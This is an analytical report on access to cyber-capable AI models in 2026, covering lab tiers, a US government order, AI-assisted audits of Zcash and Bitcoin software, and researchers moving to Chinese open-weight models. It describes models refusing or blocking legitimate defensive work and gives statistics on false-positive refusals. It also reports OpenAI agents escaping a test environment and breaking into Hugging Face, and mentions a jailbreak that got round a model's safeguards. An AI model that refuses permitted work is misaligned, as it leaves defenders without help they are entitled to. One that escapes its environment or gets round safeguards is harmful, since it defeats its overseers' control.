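The labs restrict access mainly because their models have become very good at attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was the OpenBSD flaw that Martin cited. Another was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, which many products use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the bug. In Linux, the model combined several vulnerabilities to let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine.

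OpenAI ties its safeguards to a formal scale, the Preparedness Framework, with High and Critical as the relevant levels for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human intervention; or
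- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and reported that it had completed a simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra some weeks later, it described the model as its first Critical model and the most capable it had deployed broadly. The Critical rating affected the model's safeguards but did not prevent its public release.

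GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, has the same rating but far narrower distribution. Even organisations with Daybreak Red need further approval to use it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), OpenAI had the model reproduce 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, and it developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 Firefox flaws that were new to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which classed them as high severity.

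Besides the risk of stolen or dishonest accounts, an agent may do things its user did not request. In July, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its users or makers did not intend. OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to run such agents away from the open internet and to limit what they could do. It later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains. The risk of unrequested actions gives a custodian reason for caution even if every employee is honest.

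Nothing in the labs' reasoning implies that restrictions can last. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other AI companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that was right, a defender who got access in October had already lost much of the head start. The signatories could have used the same forecast to argue for quick access.

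The arrangement also gives two companies considerable influence over a field they do not belong to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that competition between security firms had long depended on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depended on access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone refused access can do about it. The labs have since published fairly detailed criteria, but the main recourse for those refused is still to apply again.

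### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

On 2 June, the White House published Executive Order 14409, which provides for the government to examine certain frontier models before their release and before any other trusted partner sees them. Participation is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Even with the early access that the open letter requested, a maintainer would therefore get a model examined this way only after the government.

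Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. PortlandHODL's later proposal of access for US citizens would also have required nationality checks, although a programme could carry them out by examining passports before admitting anyone.

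The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak that Amazon had found, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with the matter said the jailbreak allowed Fable to write proofs of concept, small demonstrations that researchers use to show that a flaw is real. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned prompts meant for defensive work. In her view, no fix could prevent this without making the model less useful to defenders.

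Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. He told Axios that Amazon's findings did not seem to be unique to Anthropic's models, and feared that the government had created a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Other researchers pointed out that Chinese developers and state hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. Two months later, the crypto signatories made much the same argument about the labs' safeguards rather than a government order.

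Anthropic's tests supported Stamos on the technical point. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that several weaker models could also identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. These models included Kimi K2.7, an earlier version of the Chinese model that Bitcoin developers would turn to in August. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also conceded that its safeguards deliberately block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, and that the jailbreak had only unlocked one of them.

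The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions entirely. Vetted customers got Mythos back four days before the general public got Fable. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The episode showed anyone outside those groups that they could lose access to an American model overnight for reasons that neither they nor the lab controlled.

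Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly took up that point in a letter to senior officials on 3 August, the day before Cointelegraph published its interviews (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but objected to the government imposing restrictions case by case, without public standards. They argued that customers would avoid relying on a model if they could not predict whether it would remain available, and that cheap Chinese models were the obvious alternative. They added that the company that OpenAI's models had broken into in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work.

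The senators also suggested that labs might be "overcorrecting" in response to an opaque government process. This might explain why some crypto developers were refused that summer, but the senators offered no evidence that either lab had tightened its safeguards for that reason. Anthropic's April announcement shows that it had planned restrictions before the government intervened. The senators wanted Congress to pass a law with clear rules, and in the meantime asked the administration to answer nine questions within 30 days. One was about the notice, evidence and appeal that an AI company should get when the government restricts its model, but the senators did not ask for similar protection for researchers whom a lab turns away.

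## Which crypto organisations had access and which did not

Project Glasswing began without any crypto companies, but Coinbase had access to Mythos by June. It signed the Bitcoin Policy Institute's letter two months later, so not every signatory lacked access.

An organisation could also benefit from a strong model without having an account. With direct use, as at Coinbase, a company's own engineers can choose which code to scan, ask follow-up questions and repeat the scan whenever the code changes. Alternatively, the lab can audit a project's code with the model and pass on the results, as Anthropic did for Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency. A project can also hire a security contractor, which uses whatever models it has and delivers a report. Everyone else can buy a public model and work within its safeguards.

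The table gives each organisation's position at the end of August 2026, as far as public statements reveal it.

| Organisation | Restricted model | Other known use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Mythos, by June | AI across its security work, models not named |
| Payward, owner of the exchange Kraken | Mythos 5, announced 17 August | None described |
| FIS and HackerOne | Mythos | Neither is a crypto company |
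| Zcash developers | Audit by Anthropic with Mythos in June | Public models, directly and through contractors |
| Binance | None, by its own account | Public Anthropic models and its own tools |
| Fireblocks | None as of April | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Uniswap Labs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ethereum Foundation | Unclear | Coordinated agents on undisclosed models |

### Exchanges, custodians and Ethereum

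On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, The Information reported that Coinbase and Binance were trying to get access to it, according to DL News. Shopifreaks' *Major crypto exchanges including Coinbase and Binance are racing to access Anthropic’s* (2026), a short digest of the same story, reports that Philip Martin of Coinbase described "close communication" with Anthropic. Hayden Adams, chief executive of Uniswap Labs, which develops a DeFi trading service, was still asking on X for a contact at Anthropic.

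Martin wrote in late May that Coinbase was already using AI to check its applications, simulate attacks on its own systems and harden its infrastructure. If Coinbase received Mythos before 12 June, it then lost access to the model for at least two weeks under the government's order.

Payward announced its admission to Glasswing a week after the open letter. The letter may not have prompted the admission, since a week is short for vetting and Payward (2026) attributed its access to the US government's decision to allow American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. It argued that exchanges belong in that category because their order books and custody systems run continuously and attract attackers as capable as those who target power grids. Payward planned to scan all its systems over the following weeks and report any flaws in other people's code to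 the maintainers. Some volunteer maintainers could therefore benefit indirectly from Mythos, but only if Payward used their software.

FIS and HackerOne also had access to Mythos, but their connection to crypto is indirect. FIS sells banking and payments technology, and HackerOne runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting bugs. Being a client of either does not give a crypto company access to the model.

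Binance still had no access to the restricted models. Its security chief, Jimmy Su, described unsuccessful attempts to gain it. In April the exchange was testing its systems with publicly available Anthropic models. Fireblocks, which supplies custody technology to financial institutions, was in a similar position that month. It said Opus 4.6 had already exposed vulnerabilities that no earlier audit had found, Shopifreaks reported. If accurate, that is an encouraging result for a public model. Fireblocks' April statement doesn't show whether it later gained access to Mythos.

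The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, ran several coordinated AI agents but did not disclose which models they used. The models could have been restricted, public or open-weight, so the project doesn't show that the foundation had privileged access. In February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, an outside company, Octane, disclosed that its AI had found a serious bug in Nethermind, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network. The bug could have stopped about 38% of Ethereum's validators, the computers that propose and approve blocks, from building blocks locally, according to CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap*. Developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

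### What public models found in Zcash

The Zcash case is the best documented, and most of it happened before Mythos was involved. Zcash is based on Bitcoin's code and adds shielded pools, in which the blockchain hides who paid whom and how much. Because nodes can't see these amounts to add them up, each shielded payment carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the payment obeys the rules without revealing its details. A flaw in the proof system could let someone create money that nobody can see.

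In March the researcher Alex Sol reported that zcashd, the older of Zcash's two node programs, failed to check proofs for an obsolete pool when it added new blocks. The error dated from July 2020, and the pool still held about 25,424 ZEC, the Zcash currency. *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) credited Sol with finding the error "with the help of AI" but did not name the model. Large mining pools installed a patch within three days. In April Sol reported several more flaws, one of which would have let an attacker crash nodes with a specially made transaction. The engineers used Opus 4.6 for parts of the analysis and repair of these flaws, according to *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026).

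Meanwhile, a grants committee had hired the security firm Least Authority to examine five Zcash code repositories with AI. The firm's agents, running on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, proposed possible flaws, and experienced auditors checked them by hand. Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* reports 47 confirmed issues after seven weeks, including six of high severity and twelve classed as informational. The auditors rejected many other proposed flaws as duplicates or false alarms.

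They delivered their final reports on 29 May. That day Taylor Hornby, a security engineer working for the Swiss non-profit Shielded Labs, found a far worse flaw in Orchard, the current shielded pool. Hornby was using Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before.

The flaw was in Orchard's circuit, the set of equations that every valid proof must satisfy. An Orchard address contains two points on an elliptic curve, g_d and pk_d. To show that a spender controls the money, the circuit has to confirm that pk_d = [ivk] g_d, meaning that g_d multiplied by a secret number, ivk, gives pk_d. Because one equation was missing, a dishonest spender could substitute another point for g_d in part of the multiplication and still pass the check. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54496*, an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, this broke the link between a note (a unit of shielded money)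 and its nullifier, the marker that nodes record to stop anyone from spending the same note twice. The entry rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

Hornby and the model wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit ZEC on a private test network. The flaw had been there since May 2022. Developers closed it within days, but Orchard's privacy prevents cryptography alone from showing whether someone had exploited it earlier. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) thought earlier exploitation was unlikely, partly because many expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for four years.

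Least Authority had apparently missed the flaw, although its review covered the relevant repositories. The firm regretted that Opus 4.8 had come out too late for it to use. The newer model may have helped Hornby, but Hornby also knew Zcash deeply, had built custom tools and focused on one circuit, while Least Authority searched five repositories broadly. These two searches alone can't show how much the model contributed compared with those other advantages. CryptoSlate also cautioned that Zcash had not independently verified what the AI contributed.

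Shielded Labs wrote that Hornby used AI tools "available only to white-hat security researchers", but Opus 4.8, the model he used, was on general sale. The phrase may refer to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. If so, he was using a public model under terms not available to the general public, which might explain why it helped to write a working exploit.

### The Mythos audit

Shielded Labs then asked Anthropic to examine the Zcash protocol with Mythos, and supplied the prompts. According to Yellow's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws*, Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, announced on X in mid-June that the audit had found no further serious bugs. News of the Orchard flaw had briefly cut the price of ZEC by more than half.

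The result is some evidence that the code has no other serious flaws, because a strong model had searched for grave errors with guidance from people who had just found one, and another counterfeiting bug would certainly have qualified as serious. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is. Wilcox did not define "serious", so the audit may have found lesser flaws. Shielded Labs promised further details but seems not to have published them, so outsiders don't know which repositories Mythos read, how long it ran or how many suspected flaws people dismissed afterwards. Shielded Labs also did not report an obvious control test, which was to give Mythos the unrepaired Orchard circuit without a hint and see whether it found the known bug. Without such a test, a clean result could come from sound code or from a poor search.

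The software that runs a sound protocol can also have bugs, which an audit of the protocol's rules might miss. In the second half of May, the Zcash Foundation fixed 13 security issues in Zebra, the newer node program. Its *ZF Engineering Update* (2026) says several could have let a stranger crash a node remotely. No code review could reveal whether counterfeit coins already existed, so Shielded Labs proposed a network upgrade that would move Orchard's coins into a new pool and count them on the way.

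The audit firm zkSecurity later spent a week on Orchard's code and wrote a formal verification of the whole Orchard circuit in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof covers only the circuit, but it gives stronger assurance than a scan that finds no bugs, because it applies to every possible input if the specification is right. The firm reported high confidence in the circuit but warned that finding no bugs elsewhere did not guarantee there were none.

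Any clean scan also goes out of date. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), by two of the firm's researchers, describes scanning OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, then repeating the work as soon as newer versions came out. Their AI auditor eventually found a critical bug in one of OpenVM's libraries. Zcash got its Mythos result once, from a model that Anthropic has since replaced, while a developer with an account could have run the scan again.

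### What the admissions have in common

Anthropic did not exclude crypto as an industry. Size alone was not enough to gain access, since Binance, the world's largest exchange, did not have it. Among the known members, Coinbase and Payward are both large American companies that hold customers' money, and Payward described itself as critical infrastructure. FIS, another known member, fits that description more easily because banks rely on its systems.

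Nationality probably mattered more after the government's June order. Organisations from more than fifteen countries had joined Glasswing just before the order, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5 was first restored to "a set of US organizations". In September an unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), still described access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, as limited to US organisations. That limit would have excluded Binance regardless of what Su said to Anthropic. It does not explain why Adams, who runs an American company, was still looking for someone to talk to in April.

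Regulation is harder to assess as an explanation because it overlaps with the others. Large American exchanges are regulated, but they also have legal departments, security certifications and staff whom a lab can identify. Any of these could have made them easier to approve.

Contacts may also have helped. According to the same guide, organisations could request Mythos 5.1 through their account team at Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and vetted defenders could also apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Volunteers who maintain wallet libraries generally have no such account team, unlike companies with large cloud bills. Shielded Labs, a small organisation, did get Anthropic's attention, but it had just used an Anthropic model to help uncover one of the year's most alarming crypto bugs. The effect of contacts is also hard to separate from that of importance, because a lab is more likely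 to respond to a company it already considers important.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a count of crypto members, and a count would not give an acceptance rate without the number of applicants. A company may keep its access quiet for security reasons, and a company that a lab rejected may not want its customers to know. Most known cases are ones that an executive chose to mention, and nearly all concern Anthropic. OpenAI also admitted individuals, including Hamilton, whose employer might not appear on a list of members.

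Since October the public record has become even less reliable as a guide to who has access, because individuals can apply for Mythos without belonging to a Glasswing organisation. Price is also less of an obstacle, as Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Companies that still can't get direct access may be able to hire someone who has it. EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was giving approved security partners its cyber models.

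## A vetted researcher blocked, and the turn to Chinese open-weight models

Even approved customers could not always get help from OpenAI's models. Rob Hamilton's company, AnchorWatch, insures people who keep their own bitcoin, so a hidden flaw in a popular wallet could cost it a great deal. Hamilton also led the Bitcoin Red Team with Calle. According to Bitcoin Magazine, he had completed OpenAI's identity check months before he began using its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Hamilton said OpenAI admitted him on a Saturday in August and restricted him the next morning.

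### Hamilton's two blocks

At the time, Hamilton was analysing a codebase that he had "already responsibly disclosed", in the magazine's words, which presumably means that he had privately told its maintainers about a flaw. Researchers have good reasons to keep working after such a report, since a first patch may not fully close the hole and programmers often repeat a mistake elsewhere in the same code. Hamilton announced that he would return to Chinese open-weight models. "Black hats will not hit these issues. The white hats will", he wrote, using "black hats" to mean people who look for flaws to exploit them. He is right about attackers who run open-weight models, but those who used OpenAI's service would meet the same filters as Hamilton, and probably stricter ones if they lacked approval.

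The sequence of events suggests that Hamilton posted on Sunday 9 August, although Cointelegraph dated the post to a Tuesday. The Red Team had started scanning only that week, so the Saturday was probably 8 August. OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, the tier that Hamilton received "days later", on Monday 10 August. He could still have waited until Tuesday to post about something that happened on Sunday.

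Daybreak Blue gave Hamilton more access than he had before the weekend, but OpenAI blocked him again within 19 minutes, while he was red-teaming Bitcoin infrastructure (attacking it as a test). He was probably using GPT-5.6 Sol, since Blue launched with that model. Bitcoin Magazine does not name the model he used the first time or the Chinese models he returned to.

Almost everything known about the two blocks comes from Hamilton. Bitcoin Magazine does not include his requests, the error messages or a reply from OpenAI. "Infrastructure" could mean a copy of public code on his own computer or somebody's live server, and OpenAI would have much better grounds for stopping tests run on a live server without the owner's consent. It is also unclear whether OpenAI suspended his access or only stopped particular requests.

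OpenAI's documents suggest possible reasons for the second block. The launch announcement directed red teams to Daybreak Red, the higher tier, so the block may have been intended. But the same announcement listed vulnerability discovery among the uses of Blue. A person who looks for flaws in a wallet by trying to steal from it is doing both red-teaming and vulnerability discovery, and could hardly tell in advance which tier a given request would need. If Hamilton was asking for working exploits, the new tier would have made almost no difference, because the model, as trained, still refused nearly all such requests.

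OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Blue removed the outer filters, but its troubleshooting guide warned approved customers that the system might still block, slow or reroute a request if it looked high-risk or was "too ambiguous to safely complete". A customer who had read only the announcement would reasonably have expected fewer interruptions than the guide allowed for. OpenAI also mistakenly removed Blue from some individual accounts. That may have contributed to the researcher being blocked, but losing approval would not by itself explain a block in the middle of a task.

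Other complaints make Hamilton's more credible, although not all are fully independent of his. PortlandHODL, whose posts the magazine quotes beside Hamilton's, builds software for Hamilton's company, AnchorWatch. He joked that an American model answers "You're absolutely right!" where a Chinese one reports "78 critical vulnerabilities found". The 78 is a model's own count, so it is good evidence that the Chinese model would attempt the job but much weaker evidence of how vulnerable the code is. Pouliot, who runs a different company, complained that OpenAI's models refused "anything related to Bitcoin", even outside security. OpenAI's help pages contain no such rule. A filter might be flagging talk of private keys and transfers, but that is a guess.

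The best corroboration comes from outside crypto. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading American AI models to analyse data from the attack. The models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The headline is somewhat overstated, since Hugging Face described using the model to study the break-in, but there is little doubt about the refusals. In response, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hamilton was already in that programme when OpenAI first blocked him, so admission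 would not have solved his problem.

### The Bitcoin Red Team's scans

The Red Team formed after the Coldcard thefts to find other dangerous flaws before thieves did. Its first results came from 16 volunteers, who scanned wallets, Lightning programs and software libraries and reported credible findings privately to the developers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Models Used to Find Flaws in Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2026). The team did most of the scanning with Kimi K3, but also used GLM-5.2 and, as far as the restrictions allowed, models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

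Moonshot AI had announced that it would publish K3's weights at the end of July, only days before the scans began. Calle, who had created the Bitcoin payment system Cashu, described the campaign as a collision between "decades of human open source slop" and two weeks of Kimi K3.

In 29.8 hours the group covered 390 projects and recorded 4,962 potential issues, or nearly 13 per project. *Bitcoin Red Team Audit* (Francis, 2026) lists 85 of these as critical and 635 as high severity, together about 14.5% of the total. Test code had reproduced 21.4% of all the findings, or about 1,060. The other 3,900 or so rested on a model's reading of the code and any checking a volunteer had managed to do.

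The volunteers cannot have spent long on most of the findings. Even if all 16 had worked all 29.8 hours without sleep, they would have had less than six minutes for each one. By comparison, Least Authority's auditors spent seven weeks on five Zcash repositories and confirmed 47 issues. The two totals measure different things, so they don't show that the volunteers were a hundred times more productive.

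A finding that nobody has reproduced may still be a real flaw. It counts as a false alarm only once someone shows that the code cannot behave as the finding describes, for instance because an earlier check always rejects the dangerous input. The volunteers had 390 projects to cover in 30 hours, so they probably didn't try to test many of the findings. Writing a test can be harder than spotting the error. For a flaw in Lightning software, someone may have to start two nodes, open a payment channel between them and bring it into the exact state in which the error appears. A flaw in a hardware wallet may appear only on the device.

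A reproduced error is real, but a thief may not be able to use it, because the test may rely on input that no outsider could deliver to the function. One mistake in a shared library may also turn up as a separate finding in every project that includes the library.

The severity ratings need similar care, because the published figures do not show how many of the 720 severe issues were among the 1,060 with a working test. From the totals alone, it could be all of them or none. Francis' headline still refers to 85 critical flaws as if the group had confirmed each one. The meaning of "critical" also varies. Bitcoin Core reserves the word for threats to the whole network, while a scanner may apply it to a bug that would empty one little-used wallet.

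By 8 August the group had scanned 501 projects and recorded 7,958 findings, 1,280 of them high or critical, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Since the first count, the number of projects had grown by 28% and the number of findings by 60%. The volunteers had either searched the newer projects more thoroughly or gone back over some of the earlier ones. At the original rate, about 1,700 of the findings would have had a working test, but the magazine gives no later rate.

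### What the maintainers found

Calle wrote that maintainers across the scanned projects had validated many of the critical and high-severity reports. This is better evidence of real danger than any of the totals, because maintainers know the code and have little to gain from exaggerating its faults. But the public has only Calle's account of these validations, which gives no count. The team did not name the affected projects, which was sensible while their users remained exposed, but outsiders therefore cannot look up the fixes and count them.

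"Response speed is very different across projects and shows how healthy each project is", Calle said, as quoted by ChinaTechNews. This is partly right, since a project that ignores a report of a critical flaw for weeks is not one to trust with money. But speed also depends on how many reports arrive together and how good they are. A volunteer who receives 30 machine-written findings in a day, most of them without a test, may need a while to find a serious one.

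Some maintainers evidently struggled with the volume, because Calle argued that they should use AI to handle it instead of complaining about "PR slop", meaning careless machine-made pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Calle also claimed that verification was now effectively free. That is hard to accept, because four-fifths of the Red Team's first findings had no working test and OpenSats was paying most of the computing bill. Maintainers also have to decide whether a proposed repair breaks something else, and a mistake there can do as much harm as the original bug.

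His other conclusions are more persuasive. Projects that had begun AI reviews months earlier were in much better shape, which suggests that the scans were finding errors the projects could have removed in advance. He wanted every project to run its own permanent AI audit and advised users to treat unmaintained software as probably broken. He thought that several people attacking the same code in different ways still found the most errors. This fits the Zcash case, in which one engineer with custom tools found the flaw that a broader review had apparently missed.

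Calle also urged developers to stop writing security-critical code in C, an old, fast language that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take over the program. Many newer languages prevent overflows by default. Switching languages would not remove logic errors, however, and Coldcard's weak random numbers show how expensive mistakes other than overflows can be.

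By mid-August Calle considered the basic scan of Bitcoin's open-source software essentially complete and most of the easy discoveries made. Lightning programs had been among the hardest to review because of their complexity. If he was right, the open-weight models had done most of what they could do quickly, and further searching would depend more on human skill or stronger models. His claim is hard to test from outside, since a scan may stop finding bugs because none remain or because the model can't recognise the rest.

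### Why safeguards stop defenders

A safeguard has to classify a request mainly from its text. Someone might upload a wallet's source code, ask whether a stranger could guess its seed phrases, and request a program that demonstrates the flaw if there is one. The wallet's maintainer needs that program to convince colleagues and later to check the patch, while a thief needs it to find the money. The thief can also claim to be the maintainer, so a stated purpose is weak evidence on its own.

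Evidence from an investigation can look even worse to a filter than a request for an exploit. After a break-in, a company has logs full of the intruder's commands and pieces of malicious code, and pasting these into a model is a normal way to find out what happened. A filter that looks for attack code will find plenty of it, which may be why Hugging Face had such trouble getting help after its break-in.

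Bulk scanning also makes defenders harder to distinguish from attackers. A maintainer typically asks about one project, perhaps for years. The Red Team downloaded hundreds of other people's projects, asked for the worst flaws in each and tried to build working demonstrations. A criminal group looking for any wallet it could rob would do much the same. A lab would miss this pattern if it examined each request separately, and reviewing the whole account would make the volunteers look more suspicious.

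The two groups differ mostly in what they do outside the conversation. Defenders report the flaw to the maintainers and keep it secret until there is a patch. But the lab must decide before either group has done anything with the answer. A record of earlier disclosures would help, and Hamilton apparently had at least one, but the filter may have had no access to that information.

OpenAI's permission rule also leaves unclear whether volunteers may test their own copies of other people's public code. An open-source licence normally lets anyone copy and study the code, but it is not a letter from the maintainer authorising a test. Collecting such letters from 501 projects, some of them abandoned, before starting would have defeated the purpose of an urgent search and told the projects that it was coming.

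Small error rates also add up over long automated work. A filter that wrongly stops one harmless request in 200 would hardly bother someone asking occasional questions, but an agent auditing a codebase may send 200 requests in a short session. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. This example shows how a filter that its maker considers accurate can block a researcher in 19 minutes, though the numbers are invented and real errors cluster because an agent keeps returning to the same suspicious code.

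Because thieves are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly honest people. If 20 of 10,000 people who ask about security are thieves, a filter that catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly stops 3% of everyone else will block 18 thieves and about 300 honest people. Roughly 94% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. A lab might still accept that result because one successful theft can do more harm than wrongly blocking 300 people, but a developer rushing to fix a wallet vulnerability would weigh it differently.

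Vetting changes these proportions by keeping most thieves out of the group. It helps the honest members only if the lab then relaxes the filter for them, and a relaxed filter makes each stolen account more dangerous. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers could still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage", as quoted by teiss. That disadvantage is smaller where both sides can download the same model. Defenders who turned to Kimi K3 had the same model as a thief using it. They were at a disadvantage only against attackers with something better, though they also lost any head start they might otherwise have had.

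### What an open-weight model offers

The main attraction was the lack of refusals. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI reported this as a danger, but it made the model appealing to the Red Team. An agent that never refuses can work through a codebase overnight, though it will do so equally well for someone who plans to steal from the software's users.

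Open-weight models would have other advantages even if American labs relaxed their safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to a particular kind of work and count on keeping them. Anthropic's customers had no assurance of keeping Fable 5, which they lost overnight in June.

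Chinese open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The Red Team, a volunteer group that needed to read 501 codebases, spent most of its computing money on Chinese models. Price alone might have led it to do so, even without the American refusals that reports of the campaign usually give as the reason.

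Developers cannot always get both these savings and the privacy. AISI used the prices that the models' makers charge on their own services. A developer who wants to keep an unpublished patch away from a Chinese company must pay an American data centre or buy suitable hardware, and either may cost more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also warns that outside hosting companies may deliver a worse version of a model than its maker does.

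Running a Chinese model in a local data centre does not remove every reason to distrust it. Wherever it runs, the model could tend, by design or by accident, to overlook certain flaws or propose weak repairs. One precaution is to have a different model check the work. Pouliot tried this when he asked his American models to review the patch he had written with a Chinese one. Their safeguards led them to refuse, which left him with less assurance about the Chinese model's work.

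Political risk is harder to manage. According to a commentary on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the Trump administration has settled its internal debate about Chinese open-weight models, concluding that their makers were stealing American intellectual property and that there had to be a reckoning. The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Either way, the government could restrict American firms from using these models or American data centres from hosting them. A downloaded copy would still work, but a regulated custodian could not ignore such an order.

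### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers usually express open-weight models' lag behind closed models in months. They take the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when closed models first reached a similar score. Published estimates range from about three to seven months, depending on the tests, the date and the models.

AISI published its estimate in July, shortly before the Bitcoin scans. It gave GLM-5.2 and several closed models 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or exploiting a known type of flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, which put it four months behind. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as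 Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled.

AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and it could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Either weakness would matter in an audit, which can include work like the short tasks, such as checking files one by one for familiar mistakes, and work like the long ones, such as finding how three minor flaws in different parts of a wallet could be combined into one theft.

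In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 was by then the best open-weight model on the group's cyber index. The lag in general ability was shorter. Epoch AI had found in May that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, and in October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months.

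| Estimate | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Leading models | About 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

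Epoch's figures for cyber ability and general ability probably differ mostly because they measure different skills. A model can nearly match closed models in writing and mathematics and still lag in finding exploits, particularly when the closed labs have recently made large advances there. The figures also cover different periods, as the cyber figure is for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, while the general figure of four months is an average for January to May.

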